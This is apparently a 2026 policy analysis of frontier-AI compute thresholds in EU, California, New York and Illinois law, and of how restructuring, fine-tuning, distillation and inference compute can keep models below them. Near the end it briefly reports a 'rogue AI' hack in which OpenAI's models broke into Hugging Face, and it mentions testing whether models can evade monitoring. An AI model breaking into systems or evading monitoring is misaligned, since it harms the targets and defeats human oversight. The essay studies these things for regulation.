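California requires a large developer to write its own safety framework and follow it, rather than setting a safety standard itself. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing that September, the bill's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must also publish reports and disclose incidents, but it does not face that penalty if it fails to. A developer that drops below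 the revenue threshold therefore loses some duties and no longer faces the fine for breaching the others.

### When a firm fine-tunes somebody else's model

Under SB 53, a model's total compute covers its first training run as well as later work, such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, by which the developer materially changes an earlier foundation model. For a laboratory that keeps training its own model, this works much like the EU's cumulative count.

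The clause is harder to apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If a laboratory publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and an unrelated firm fine-tunes it with another 10^24, the total would be 2.01 × 10^26. The tuned version is probably a frontier model, since the clause does not require the same company to have done the original training.

However, the firm that tuned it is probably not a frontier developer. That definition depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and this firm used only 1% of the threshold. Counting only the firm's own use seems the better reading, because the words "the person has used" would add very little meaning if the definition referred back to the model's total, which includes the original run. A regulator could still argue that the total is what counts.

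If it is right, the tuned version is a frontier model that no frontier developer has deployed. The laboratory must publish a report when it deploys a modified version itself, but here someone else deploys it. It is also unclear whether the laboratory must report an incident involving the tuned version, because the duty covers only "its" frontier models. During the bill's passage, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked for an exclusion for models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified, but the final definitions do not include one.

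The gap widens when the original model was trained with less than 10^26 operations. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an independent company trains it further with another 9 × 10^25, the total is 1.8 × 10^26. But neither company has used more than 10^26, so on the narrower reading neither is a frontier developer under California law. The EU's one-third rule would make the second company a provider, because it used as much compute as the first.

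### The vetoed bill's rule for derivatives

California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, had already addressed modified models more directly by giving them their own category. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines a "covered model derivative" to include an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy combined with other software, and a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its own model nor these derivatives caused mass casualties or comparable harm. A firm that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would itself have become a developer.

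The aim was to make sure a company was responsible for every version of a model. The threshold for modifiers was fixed at 3 × 10^25 operations, which was 30% of the original compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the EU's one-third, but only 3% for a model trained with 10^27. As models grew, a modifier would have become a developer after a proportionally smaller change.

The bill's cost conditions had the opposite effect. A newly trained model was covered only if its training also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million one year and half that a few years later, a laboratory could then use up to 2 × 10^26 operations without its model being covered. Read literally, the bill also counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This would have left out most fine-tuning and was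 probably a drafting mistake.

Under the derivative rule, laboratories that publish their parameters would have had to anticipate what strangers might do to their models with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 dropped the derivative category, which made open releases easier but also removed the clearest answer to who is responsible for a modified model.

### Subsidiaries, contractors, spin-offs and laboratories without revenue

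A company might also restructure itself without changing the model. The arrangements below are hypothetical, and the outcomes are readings of SB 53's text, not court decisions.

| Arrangement | Who is a frontier developer | Do the heavier duties apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A rich parent trains through a subsidiary | The subsidiary, and the parent if it initiated the training | Yes, because the affiliates' revenues are added together |
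| A rich company hires an independent contractor to train a model | The contractor, and probably the customer | Yes for the customer; the contractor's own revenue decides for the contractor |
| A company spins off its laboratory under separate control | The laboratory | Not once its own revenue for the preceding year is at or below $500 million |
| Investors fund a laboratory that sells almost nothing | The laboratory | No |

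Because the revenue test includes affiliates, a firm cannot escape it by training its models in a subsidiary with no sales. If the parent earns $10 billion, the subsidiary is still a large frontier developer. The test is less certain to cover a minority investor that supplies a laboratory with money and chips. The investor's revenue counts only if it controls the laboratory, and SB 53's definitions do not specify how large a stake amounts to control.

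The word "initiated" is meant to cover a customer that orders a model from a contractor. The customer could argue that it has not "used" computing power because the machines belong to someone else, but that argument looks weak if the customer paid for the training run and set its purpose. The contractor is also a frontier developer because it trained the model.

A large company has a better chance of escaping if it buys or licenses a finished model that a small laboratory trained on its own initiative. The buyer neither trained the model nor initiated the training, so it could put the model into its products without becoming a frontier developer. An authority would want to know when the deal was made, because a promise to buy given before training began would be good evidence that the buyer initiated it. If the company bought the laboratory instead of the model, the two would be affiliates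 and their revenues would be combined.

A spin-off removes the former parent's revenue from the laboratory's total only if the two companies are no longer under common control. They remain affiliates if one founder controls both, but there may be no common controller if a listed company distributes its laboratory's shares to thousands of scattered investors. The statute uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so it is unclear whether the former parent's revenue still counts in the year of the split. At worst, the laboratory would probably have to wait until the following January for that revenue to stop counting.

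A parent company seems unlikely to give up control of its laboratory just to escape SB 53. In the inequality from the first section, the penalty F is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for a company at the revenue threshold. The compliance saving S is probably small too. In a letter supporting the bill, Anthropic told the legislature that the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. A company that separates from its laboratory for other reasons would still get the lighter duties.

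A laboratory without revenue could raise $5 billion from investors and train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations without becoming a large frontier developer, because investment is not revenue. It would not need to restructure. If it kept the model in-house, it would not have to publish a report either, since that duty begins when a developer deploys a model. Nor would it have to provide regular summaries of internal risk, which are required only of large developers. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, and it could not retaliate against whistleblowers.

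The revenue test also lags behind fast growth. A developer that earned $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. This delay occurs even when nobody is trying to avoid the law, and it covers a period when a young company may be growing faster than its safety staff.

### How the legislature narrowed SB 53

In July 2025 the bill had one category, the "large developer", which meant anyone who had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. In an earlier analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding a $100 million revenue threshold to spare smaller start-ups. It also proposed annual independent audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have begun in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

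By September, amendments had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, removed the audit requirement, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. Two other changes matter more for restructuring.

One change removed smaller models from the bill. The July version used training compute to identify which companies it covered, then applied its reporting duties to their foundation models in general, although a developer could exclude models that posed no material catastrophic risk if it explained why. The final law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A laboratory can therefore train one very large model, distil it into several small ones and sell only those, without publishing a report on any of them. The large model remains subject to the safety framework and, at a large developer, to the summaries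 of internal risk.

The other change was to who can update the definitions. The July bill would have let California's attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology instead sends the legislature an annual report recommending whether to change the definitions. If firms find a way around the thresholds, only the legislature can change them, by passing another bill.

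The September amendments extended the bill in one respect, by covering companies that trained a model above 10^26 operations but earned less than $100 million. These companies would have had no duties under the July proposal, but they have the lighter set under the final law.

### New York's and Illinois's versions

New York reached almost the same thresholds by amending its law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would soon rewrite it. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the version she signed defined covered developers by their spending on computing, and that lawmakers had agreed to replace that test with a $500 million revenue threshold. Hochul signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

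New York's switch from a spending test to a revenue test helped laboratories with investors but few customers, because a revenue test does not count the money they spend on training. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the new definition as narrowing the group of developers with additional obligations.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. The bill had passed the state House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the threshold definitions in the three states "materially identical", and the laws differ mainly in other provisions.

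| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Separate rule for distilled models | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ownership disclosure by large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit of large developers | No | No | Every year |
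| Maximum civil penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of the three states counts the compute used to train a large model towards a smaller model distilled from it. The smaller model has its own training run, and the clause on later modifications covers changes to an existing model, not a new model trained on an older one's outputs. The EU's guidelines also leave out the larger model's training compute, so distillation lowers the count in all four jurisdictions.

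The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Illinois uses the same phrase, but SB 53's own list of definitions does not include it. If two companies planned a model together and each used 9 × 10^25 operations to train it, New York or Illinois could treat them as one developer that had used 1.8 × 10^26. The phrase might also help against a spun-off laboratory that still takes directions from its former parent. It would not cover a company that simply downloaded an unconnected company's model.

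The second difference concerns fine-tuning. New York kept California's words about the compute that a person "has used, or intends to use". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* instead covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of such a model, and those specifications include the original training run. A firm that fine-tunes a model already above 10^26 is therefore more exposed in Illinois, because a regulator could argue that the original compute counts towards the firm's own status. The phrase could also mean only the compute that the firm itself used. If the Act did apply, a firm earning less than $500 million would mainly have to file basic reports and incident notices.

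New York and Illinois both require large frontier developers to disclose who owns them. A privately held developer must list everyone who holds, or in the past five years has held, a stake of 5% or more. It must also file a new statement when ownership of a frontier model changes. This would help a regulator trace affiliates and recent sales. However, only large frontier developers have to file, so a developer that has dropped below the revenue threshold no longer discloses the ownership history that would show how it did so.

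Illinois will publish a list of the developers that have filed, which should make it easier to notice one that hasn't. The state can charge an unregistered large developer $1,000 a day.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has met the law's requirements, including those on its safety framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report. New York's bill also required third-party audits as introduced, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

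Audits make it more expensive to be a large developer, so companies save more by avoiding that status. Audits do little to detect restructuring, because a company that places itself below the thresholds has no duty to hire an auditor. Nobody outside the company routinely checks its compute estimate.

A company gains little by restructuring to avoid only one state's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, since developers offer their models across the country. No federal law has overridden any of them. All three let a developer meet some or all of its duties by following a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent. In June 2026, however, President Trump's administration set up only a voluntary review of new frontier models.

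### Whether to regulate the company or the model

Several of SB 53's duties make more sense for a company than for a model, because an organisation protects parameters from theft, supervises staff and controls internal use across all its projects. A company-based rule is harder to escape by redesigning a single product. The legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

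Revenue is also easier to check than compute. A company's accounts show whether it passed $500 million last year, while an outsider has to estimate how many operations a training run took. Revenue does reasonably well on the three criteria that the July version of SB 53 required the attorney general to consider: whether developers could learn their status in advance, how simple the test was, and whether outsiders could verify it.

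Critics argued that a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wanted SB 53 to focus on "model risk, not developer size", and pointed to DeepSeek, a comparatively small Chinese company that had built an influential model. These groups represent many large companies, which had an interest in having smaller rivals share the regulatory burden. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by the experts Newsom appointed after his veto, had called thresholds based on company size "generally undesirable". It also cited DeepSeek, and warned that such thresholds could cover established firms from other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

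SB 53 largely avoids the second problem, because a high-revenue supermarket chain has no duties unless it also trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. The DeepSeek example is a weaker argument against the revenue threshold than it looks, because removing the threshold would still leave out a small company whose model took fewer operations than that. The change would only extend the full set of duties to low-revenue companies that train above 10^26. Despite their low revenue, those companies are unlikely to be small, since SB 1047 treated a training run of that size as one that could cost more than $100 million.

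This suggests that the better objection is to using revenue to measure size. A laboratory's spending on training is a better indicator of what it can build than its sales are, and New York's first version used a similar measure. But spending is harder to verify, and a fixed dollar amount buys more compute as prices fall.

Newsom criticized the compute threshold when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones the bill targeted. He later signed SB 53, which sets its threshold at the same number of operations. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day need further legislation.

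A company that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations has no duties under SB 53, however much it earns. The July version of the bill would have partly addressed this by also covering the other foundation models of any company with one model above the threshold. A developer could still have avoided the duties by never training a model that large, but it could not have kept one large model in-house and sold unreported copies distilled from it. This version would also have required more paperwork for models that pose little danger.

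California can still reconsider which companies SB 53 covers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists this among the design choices the state faces as it puts the law into practice. The Department of Technology, whose first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, may propose criteria based on what a model can do instead of its training compute or its developer's revenue.

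## Capable models trained below the compute lines

The EU, California, New York and Illinois all use training compute to pick out the models that need the closest attention. This works only if a model needs a lot of compute to become very capable. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models fall below the threshold in all three states, but not necessarily below the EU's, which is ten times lower.

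### Why lawmakers count operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue for using training compute to decide which models to regulate. A developer can calculate it easily and estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. A company that rents out chips can confirm the figure without learning how the model works. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold does not affect small firms. A developer that trains less to stay below the threshold usually ends up with a weaker model, which removes much of the reason for concern.

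The last point rests on scaling laws, which are formulas for how loss changes with training compute, fitted to experimental results. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and it has a floor because no model can predict text perfectly. Google DeepMind researchers published the best-known scaling law, the Chinchilla law, in 2022. Under this law, the loss above the floor is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute, so ten times the compute cuts that part of the loss by about 29%.

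Models with lower loss are usually more capable, but the relationship is imprecise, and capabilities are only one part of risk. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to choose which models to examine, then using later tests to determine which safeguards a model needs.

A scaling law also describes one way of building and training a model, and the methods keep improving. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this software progress as reducing the training compute needed for the same capability, through better algorithms or data. Heim and Koessler expected software progress to weaken thresholds gradually, but it has been fast. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale and estimated that the compute needed for the same capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate,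 a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, and less than 10^25 after about 15 months.

A developer can also save compute more abruptly. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos examine four techniques for doing so and estimate how much compute each saves.

### Heavy fine-tuning

A developer can train a model to just below a threshold and then continue training it on broad, general-purpose data. If the law counts only the first run, the model stays below the threshold however much compute the second run uses. Pistillo and Villalobos were worried mainly about a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. The EU and California both count fine-tuning by the original developer, so using the loophole now usually requires a second company to do the fine-tuning.

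Ordinary fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, and they wanted a line that would separate it from disguised retraining. Their estimate is therefore not a saving but the smallest amount of extra training that detectably improves a model's general abilities. Loss in the Chinchilla data had a standard deviation of about 1%, so they took a 2% improvement as the smallest that one could be confident was real. With the Chinchilla exponent, this requires

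0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, or 14.4% more. They rounded it up and proposed counting fine-tuning once it passes 15% of the original compute, whether in one run or several.

The derivation appears to contain an error. The exponent of 0.15 applies only to the part of the loss above the floor, while the 2% refers to the whole loss. With the floor included, a 2% improvement on the Chinchilla model would take about three times the compute, and the same improvement on a larger model would take more. The law also describes pretraining, the large first run on general text. Heim and Koessler point out that nobody has an equivalent law for fine-tuning, which is one reason they would leave fine-tuning out of the compute count.

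A line at 15% would also miss effective methods that use little compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite UL2R, which greatly improved a language model's performance on some tasks using only 0.1% to 1% of its pretraining compute. Heim and Koessler quote estimates that improvements made after pretraining can help as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

Kaplan's more recent figures are consistent with this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The test settings differed, so small gaps mean little. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model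 for succeeding at practice tasks. The scores show how much models gained after pretraining but not how much compute the gains took, so they can't confirm or replace the 14.4% figure.

### Reusing an earlier model

A developer with access to a trained model can use it to train a new one. In distillation, the earlier model serves as the teacher and the new one as the student. Kickstarting is similar but lets the student outperform the teacher. Reincarnation, a reinforcement learning method, uses a previously trained system to train a new one faster. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that these techniques can cut the compute needed for a given capability by up to about a factor of ten.

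The paper's tenfold figure combines results that measure different things. TinyBERT, a distilled language model, was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. A kickstarted system matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer training steps. Reincarnated systems needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier system, and 2 to 5 times less to beat it. The paper's most direct comparison is between distilled and ordinary language models, where the best distilled models reached the same performance with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. A tenfold saving is probably closer to the upper limit than to a typical result.

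These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher. A laboratory that had to build a teacher just to produce one student would use more compute in total than if it trained the student without one. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or the laboratory has other uses for it.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a variant with an "incognito" teacher, in which the developer trains a model above the threshold, never launches it, and sells only a student trained below the threshold. This works only if the authorities don't look at models that stay inside the company. Laboratories do have suitable teachers. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's disclosure, describes three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, the last of them well ahead of the company's strongest public model. But every model is unreleased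 for a while, and nothing suggests that Anthropic held these back to escape a duty.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. The first would regulate any student model whose teacher was above the threshold. The second would divide the threshold by ten whenever a developer reuses a model, giving 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The first is fairer to developers whose student model had a weak teacher, but it requires an authority to know which model was the teacher. This is easy to establish when one company has both models, but hard when a competitor has collected the teacher's answers through ordinary queries.

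### Growing a small model into a large one

In model expansion, a developer trains a small model, adds new parameters to it and trains the larger result. Because part of the larger model is already trained, it improves faster than a model that starts from random parameters. In published experiments, this reduced the compute needed by 20% to 76%. With savings in that range, a developer could build the equivalent of a model trained with 10^26 operations using between 2.4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold.

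The range comes from experiments on small models. One method saved 44.7% on BERT-Base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters, and 22.5% on a version of GPT-2. The 76% comes from an image classifier, and the same technique saved only 39.2% on BERT-Base. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, and savings do not always carry over. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* distinguishes improvements that help models of every size from those that help only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of the second kind, a design that saves 10% at 10^20 operations but makes a run four times as efficient at 10^25. Small experiments can therefore understate or overstate a saving, and it isn't clear which they do for expansion.

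The EU and California both count the compute used to train the small model toward the total, so a developer can't hide it. The total is still lower if the developer needs fewer operations overall, because neither law adds operations the developer didn't perform.

### More computation at the time of use

A model can also do better if it uses more computation on each request. It might write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce a thousand answers from which a program picks the best. This computation happens after training, and neither EU law nor SB 53 counts it.

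Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request can make up for about 100 times less training compute. The benefit usually levels off beyond that, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more computation per request can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. The figures come from an earlier study by Villalobos and David Atkinson and from experiments in which models made repeated attempts at the same problem. On one benchmark, ten times as many attempts helped about as much as five times the training compute. Repeated attempts help most when a program can check the answers, for example by running code or verifying a sum, so these results are weak evidence about tasks such as giving advice.

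The extra computation also recurs with every token the model produces. A model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 per token. Using 10^14 instead might make it as capable as a model trained with 10^26, which would use about 10^12 per token. The developer saves almost 10^26 operations in training but uses roughly 10^14 more on every token, so the saving is gone after a trillion tokens. A service with 100 million users who each received 1,000 tokens a day would reach that in ten days. This approach suits a company that runs a few very hard problems, including its own research, much better than one with a popular chatbot.

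Newer measurements confirm that this kind of computation matters, although they don't show how much training computation it can replace. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that standard tests limit how much computation an AI agent may use, and that raising the limit changes the agent's measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. Earlier results from the institute, published in March 2026, suggest that modest limits understate what models can do in cyberattacks.

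### Counting a modified model and a distilled one

Suppose a laboratory trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and someone then trains it further with another 3 × 10^25. Or suppose a laboratory trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and someone uses its answers to train a student model with 2 × 10^25. The legal result depends partly on whether the laboratory does the later training itself.

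| Who does the later training | EU count and result | California count for the resulting model | Frontier developer in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model: the laboratory | 1.1 × 10^26; systemic-risk model | 1.1 × 10^26; frontier model | The laboratory |
| Base model: another company | 1.1 × 10^26; the second company becomes a provider with systemic-risk duties | 1.1 × 10^26; probably a frontier model | Probably neither company |
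| Student: the laboratory | 2 × 10^25, plus the cost of producing private training answers; systemic-risk model | 2 × 10^25; not a frontier model | The laboratory, because of the teacher |
| Student: another company | The same | 2 × 10^25; not a frontier model | Only the teacher's laboratory |

In the base-model case, the later training uses 37.5% as much compute as the original training, so another company that does it exceeds the EU's one-third threshold. If that company had used 2.6 × 10^25 operations, it would have stayed below the threshold, and the finished model would hardly have differed. Neither company has itself used more than 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold.

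The student remains a systemic-risk model in the EU because its own training used twice the threshold of 10^25 operations. The developer would have to cut that training by more than half to get below the threshold, and the total could still exceed it under the rule on synthetic data. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a teacher with a trillion parameters would use 2 × 10^24 operations to write a trillion tokens of private answers. A student trained on those answers with 9 × 10^24 operations would total 1.1 × 10^25.

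In California, the reporting duty does not cover the student model, but a laboratory that also trained the teacher is still a frontier developer. Its remaining duties mostly concern its frontier models, though, and the public may only ever use the student.

The company itself escapes the duties only if every model it trains uses 10^26 operations or fewer, for instance if the teacher model had used 9 × 10^25. Under EU law, whether the model is covered and whether the company is covered differ less, because a provider owes most of its duties separately for each model.

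### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish discussed the policy consequences on the same day as Kaplan's post. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs do not get much bigger. He acknowledged that publishing the information would somewhat weaken Anthropic's competitive position, since laboratories normally keep their training compute secret.

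*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pretraining. That leaves open whether Anthropic also counted the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU would add when the data are not public. Anthropic's total for a given model may therefore differ from the one the Commission would expect.

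"Most" also implies that some models were above the line. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public information, noted in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 without contradicting the statement. If either did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer in California, and its smaller models are exempt only from the duties that attach to individual models. Nesov had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26, but he now thinks some Opus models were probably below 10^26. An informed outsider was therefore probably wrong by a factor of three or more, which weakens the argument that outsiders can easily verify compute. A cloud company could make a better estimate from its usage records, but a laboratory that owns its chips may not use a cloud company.

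McCandlish also said, according to IT之家, that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident, a break-in by OpenAI's models, not Anthropic's, outside regulation. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state had said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The reason may be compute, but SB 53 also limits which events count as critical safety incidents, and most of the categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk. Lowering the compute threshold would not change those categories. If McCandlish is right, the incident is an observed case of a model falling outside the law while its maker, presumably a frontier developer because of its other models, remained covered.

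OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state published recommendations from a group that Governor Newsom had convened. They include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

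Low training compute is not evidence that a company meant to avoid a law. Compute is expensive, so a laboratory that can build the same model with a third as much has good reason to do so. Anthropic published the figure itself and has asked for a lower threshold that would cover more of its models, which a company trying to avoid the law would not normally do. A cluster of training runs ending just below 10^26 operations would be weak evidence of intent, but outsiders cannot look for one while laboratories keep their totals secret.

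### The dispute over a threshold of 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers, IT之家 reports. McCandlish said the change could affect Anthropic more than most other developers because Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models take roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so the rules would reach developers of much weaker systems. He also said small firms and independent developers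 would find the costs harder to bear, giving large laboratories an advantage.

Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure undercut the first part of this argument. If models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26, they are within a factor of ten of the proposed line, and only the very largest runs reach 10^27. The argument about small firms depends on what "large developer" means. If the definition includes a revenue condition like California's $500 million, a start-up would escape the heavier duties at either threshold. Without one, most small firms that train from scratch would still fall below the threshold, since Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a 10^26 run at about $100 million, which implies about $10 million for 10^25.

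Sacks's objection is stronger for small firms that adapt somebody else's model. Many open models may soon be above 10^25, and if a federal law counted the original training compute towards the modifying firm's total, a firm could come under the rules after a day of fine-tuning. A bill could avoid this by counting only the compute that a firm used itself, but it would then leave the same gap as California does for models built by two companies in turn.

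The number of models above the 10^25 FLOP line will grow in any case. At the end of 2024, around 20 models appeared to exceed it, and no known model exceeded 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. An authority could probably handle notifications for that many, but fully testing each would be a large task, and some would by then be far behind the frontier.

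A tenfold cut would also help for only a limited time. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, then after about 15 months a threshold of 10^25 would let through models as capable as those that 10^26 lets through today. Heim and Koessler agree that efficiency gains are a reason to lower thresholds, but they also give two reasons to raise them: experience may show that models of a certain size are harmless, and cheaper computing brings smaller firms above a fixed threshold. In practice, somebody needs to be able to change the threshold quickly. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold by delegated act, without a new law, but California's legislature has to pass another bill.

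Congress has not settled the matter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals: a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would go furthest by requiring approval before each release. Any of the three would give developers more reason to stay below the line than SB 53 does, since SB 53's main burden is paperwork. None would override stronger state laws, so states could keep a lower threshold than Congress chose.

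### Capability tests, training loss and research spending

A rule based on testing what a model can do would address the danger more directly than a compute threshold, and a developer could not escape it by training more efficiently. Anthropic proposes testing finished models' capabilities, testing whether they can evade monitoring, and tracking how much AI contributes to developing its successors. Radar Digital adds that independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes.

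A firm might escape duties triggered by capability by making its model look weak in the test. The AI Security Institute found that even honest results depend on how much computation the tester allows. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder*, report that testers find it increasingly difficult to gauge the abilities that matter most for AI research. Tests also require a model, so capability can't easily trigger duties that should start before training ends, such as protecting the parameters from theft. Heim and Koessler would therefore keep compute as the first filter and use tests afterwards, but a firm whose model stayed below the compute threshold would still escape the tests.

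OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The commitments would be voluntary, but a law could also set limits based on loss. Compute thresholds miss, above all, improvements in algorithms. Loss reflects these as well as added compute, so a laboratory that found a more efficient method would reach a loss limit sooner.

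But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out, and the three Sonnet models show how much more capable a developer can make a model without changing its loss. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which could bring its own safety problems. Laboratories also measure loss on different texts, so an authority would need to test every model on the same secret set of texts to compare their losses. Loss and capability may also no longer improve at the same rate. The evaluation group METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, while progress in its models' capabilities had not sped up as much.

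Research spending is harder to reduce through clever engineering than training compute, since a company that saves compute on one model usually spends it on the next. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists more than $500 million a year in AI research and development among its triggers. The others include more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than 500 AI staff and training runs above 10^26 operations. These triggers would cover a laboratory that has rich investors but no sales, and so escapes SB 53's heavier duties. They would be less effective against a small team that distils a strong model cheaply.

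*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes measuring research in computing power rather than dollars. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing between customers, safety work and improving capabilities, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. The aim is to slow development by capping the computing used to improve capabilities, but the same disclosures could also be used to decide which companies a law covers. They would include the computing used for experiments, discarded runs and unreleased teacher models, which a compute count for a single model leaves out.

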